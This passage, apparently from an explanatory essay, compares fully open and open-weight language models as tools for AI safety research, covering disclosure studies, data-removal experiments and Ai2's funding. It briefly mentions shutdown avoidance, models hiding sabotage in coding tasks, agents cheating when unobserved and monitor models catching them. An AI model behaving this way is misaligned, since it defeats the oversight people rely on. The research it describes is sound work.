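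Olmicro may be the most useful of these for a research group with little money, because it is small enough to retrain. Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on one machine with eight Nvidia B300 processors. A group could remove a subject from the published data, repeat the recipe, and have a controlled comparison within a week. The five sizes share one recipe, so a group with more money could also check whether an effect grows with model size. Ai2 predicted the largest model's average benchmark score from the four smaller ones to within 0.3 points. Nobody has tested whether traits such as a preference for avoiding shutdown are as predictable.

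Two larger releases came out in September 2026. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) presents a model from the chip company AMD that has 16 billion parameters and uses 2.8 billion of them for each token. AMD published checkpoints from every training stage, the data mixtures and the code. The other release is K2 Horizon, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. MBZUAI (2026) announced six models with up to 375 billion parameters and called them the largest fully open models in history.

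That description was not yet accurate on launch day, at least for the largest model. Its model card, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, listed the final checkpoint as released, and the intermediate checkpoints, data and training code as still to come. Where the university isn't free to redistribute text, it intends to publish a description of how it built the data. This may help another team build a similar dataset, but researchers can't search it for a passage that the model has repeated.

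### How much do open-weight developers disclose?

The developers of most models that people download release the weights but say little about the training text. In July 2026 Thinking Machines, a US company, released Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens. Willison (2026) found "almost nothing of interest" in the model's data documentation.

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward*, checked 41 releases against 24 requirements for documenting pretraining, such as naming the main datasets or explaining how the developer filtered them. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.2 requirements on average, and the 14 fully open releases met 16.1. Part of that difference follows from the definitions, because a model needs published data and code to count as fully open. The changes within each model family are more informative.

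| Family | Kind | Requirements met, oldest to newest release checked |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Open-weight | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
| Llama | Open-weight | 10, 6, 8 |
| Qwen | Open-weight | 5, 3, 3, 5 |
| OLMo | Fully open | 15, 17, 17 |
| K2 | Fully open | 17, 15 |
| Marin | Fully open | 16, 16 |

Across all families, the score fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between consecutive releases and rose in six. Of the 27 open-weight developers, 23 still gave the size of the corpus, but only five adequately explained how they had acquired it, and none published enough to rebuild it. None of the 14 fully open projects met the requirement for reporting how much of its text was in each language, although anyone with the data could work this out.

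The requirements are strict and a partial answer scores nothing, so a low score doesn't always mean that nothing was disclosed. Islam and Zaman's sample also wasn't representative. But *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores whole companies out of 100 on a wider range of subjects, points the same way. From 2024 to 2025, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14 and Anthropic 5. The index's questions changed between those years, which probably accounts for some of the fall.

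*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) analyzed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face. The share that went to models with disclosed training data fell from about 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. This share measures popularity, not supply. Researchers have more fully open models to choose from today than in 2022, and much better ones. But a finding about a fully open model is now less likely to apply directly to the models that most people run.

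### What a borrowed model can't answer

Continued training can expose a model to new text but can't remove text from its earlier training. A checkpoint from the end of training has already been trained on, for example, every story about murderous computers in its corpus. Starting from an earlier checkpoint helps only if the subject is rare, because a common one appears from the start of training. Researchers can try to make a finished model forget a subject, but O'Brien and colleagues found that a little further training restores the knowledge.

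To study the effects of removing data, outsiders therefore depend on models that somebody has already trained for that comparison. They can download a model trained on no text about dangerous biology and one trained on hardly any text about AI. DataDecide offers 25 corpora, but these differ in ordinary ways, such as their sources and filters. A researcher who suspects that business books teach models to manipulate people won't find a suitable comparison in the published suites, so she has to train her own pair of models, one with the books and one without.

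Scale is harder to judge. A model can't conceal sabotage inside a long programming task unless it can do the task, so a clean result from a weak model may provide little evidence about a strong one. Xu and colleagues concede that fully open models still trail open-weight models in their class. But the gap has narrowed. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the university's previous model outperformed Qwen 2.5 72B, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2024. The largest K2 Horizon matches or beats open-weight models up to 2.6 times its size on tests of tool use and long tasks, and competes with leading closed models.

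Few independent researchers can do much with a 375-billion-parameter model. At one byte per parameter, it occupies 375 gigabytes, so loading it takes at least five H100s, and training it further takes many more. A public institute might manage that, but a doctoral student with four processors can still realistically choose only among models of a few billion parameters, which may not show the behaviours that worry people most.

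### Do most safety questions need a corpus at all?

One could object that only a minority of safety research needs open data. Researchers should test the strongest system available if they want to know whether a chatbot gives in to a persistent user, whether an agent cheats when it seems to be unobserved, or whether a second model can catch the cheating. An open-weight model is usually better for this than a fully open one. If the question is about a commercial product, researchers have to test that product, and the obstacle is lack of access to it.

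A model trained by someone else is enough for much of the field, and a funder with a fixed budget should take that seriously. The case for relying on one is weaker when a researcher wants to explain a result as well as report it. For example, the study of identically trained models found that the pretraining run made a difference to jailbreaks, even though they seem like a typical post-training question. No one could have learned this from a single finished model.

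Openness can also help with post-training, where the valuable text is of a different kind. Tice and colleagues found that the model trained on good examples of AI became slightly more misaligned after post-training. They had used the mixture published with Olmo 3, which contains 2.15 million conversations. About 150,000 of these dealt with safety, and most of those were about refusing to help with misuse, not about an AI that deceives people or seeks power. They attribute the increase in misalignment to this mismatch. They didn't test that explanation, but they couldn't have proposed it if the mixture had been secret. Conversations like these come largely from other models and from volunteers, so website blocks hardly affect the supply.

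### Who will train the next ones?

Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026 to work on larger models than the institute could afford. Bill Hilf, who chairs the board, told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". GeekWire reported that at least ten former staff had gone to Microsoft by mid-May, including the core of the Olmo team. Luca Soldaini and Kyle Lo, who had worked on the Dolma corpus, were among them.

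The institute's main backer, a foundation created under the instructions of its late founder Paul Allen, now funds individual proposals instead of providing an annual budget. The Decoder reports that the foundation is expected to favour practical applications over open language models.

Hilf said that all of Ai2's programmes planned for 2026 were fully funded, and the institute's five-year project with the National Science Foundation and Nvidia continues. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) announced in May that the project's first computers were running. According to Ai2 (2026), the institute released new training software for large models in October. It released Olmicro, with its data, at the end of November. Ai2 still publishes everything, but the largest model in its newest suite has 2.7 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether the institute will train another model as large as the bigger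 Olmo 3.

A model trained by someone else may not have to lead on performance to be useful. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, a researcher leaving the Olmo project calls its models influential although they were "far from the frontier in performance". This is plausible for controlled experiments, since Pythia has been useful for them and was never a leading model either.

The other makers depend on different sponsors, which gives some protection. Swiss public institutions support Apertus, and Abu Dhabi's university has its own institute for building models. Marin trained on Google's chips, and Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) says that the small team will keep releasing everything, including its failures. Google, AMD and Nvidia have a commercial reason to help, because a well-documented training run advertises their hardware. That reason would disappear if open models stopped attracting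 customers. It also gives the chip companies no particular interest in a version trained without dangerous biology.

These projects also draw on the same few collections of web text. Olmo 3, Apertus and the models in both filtering studies were all trained mainly on pages collected by Common Crawl. If publishers forced the published corpora offline, the finished models would remain available, as Pythia has, and researchers could continue training them. But researchers would gradually lose the ability to check what those models were trained on, and developers would have to train the next generation on older text or on text they couldn't share.
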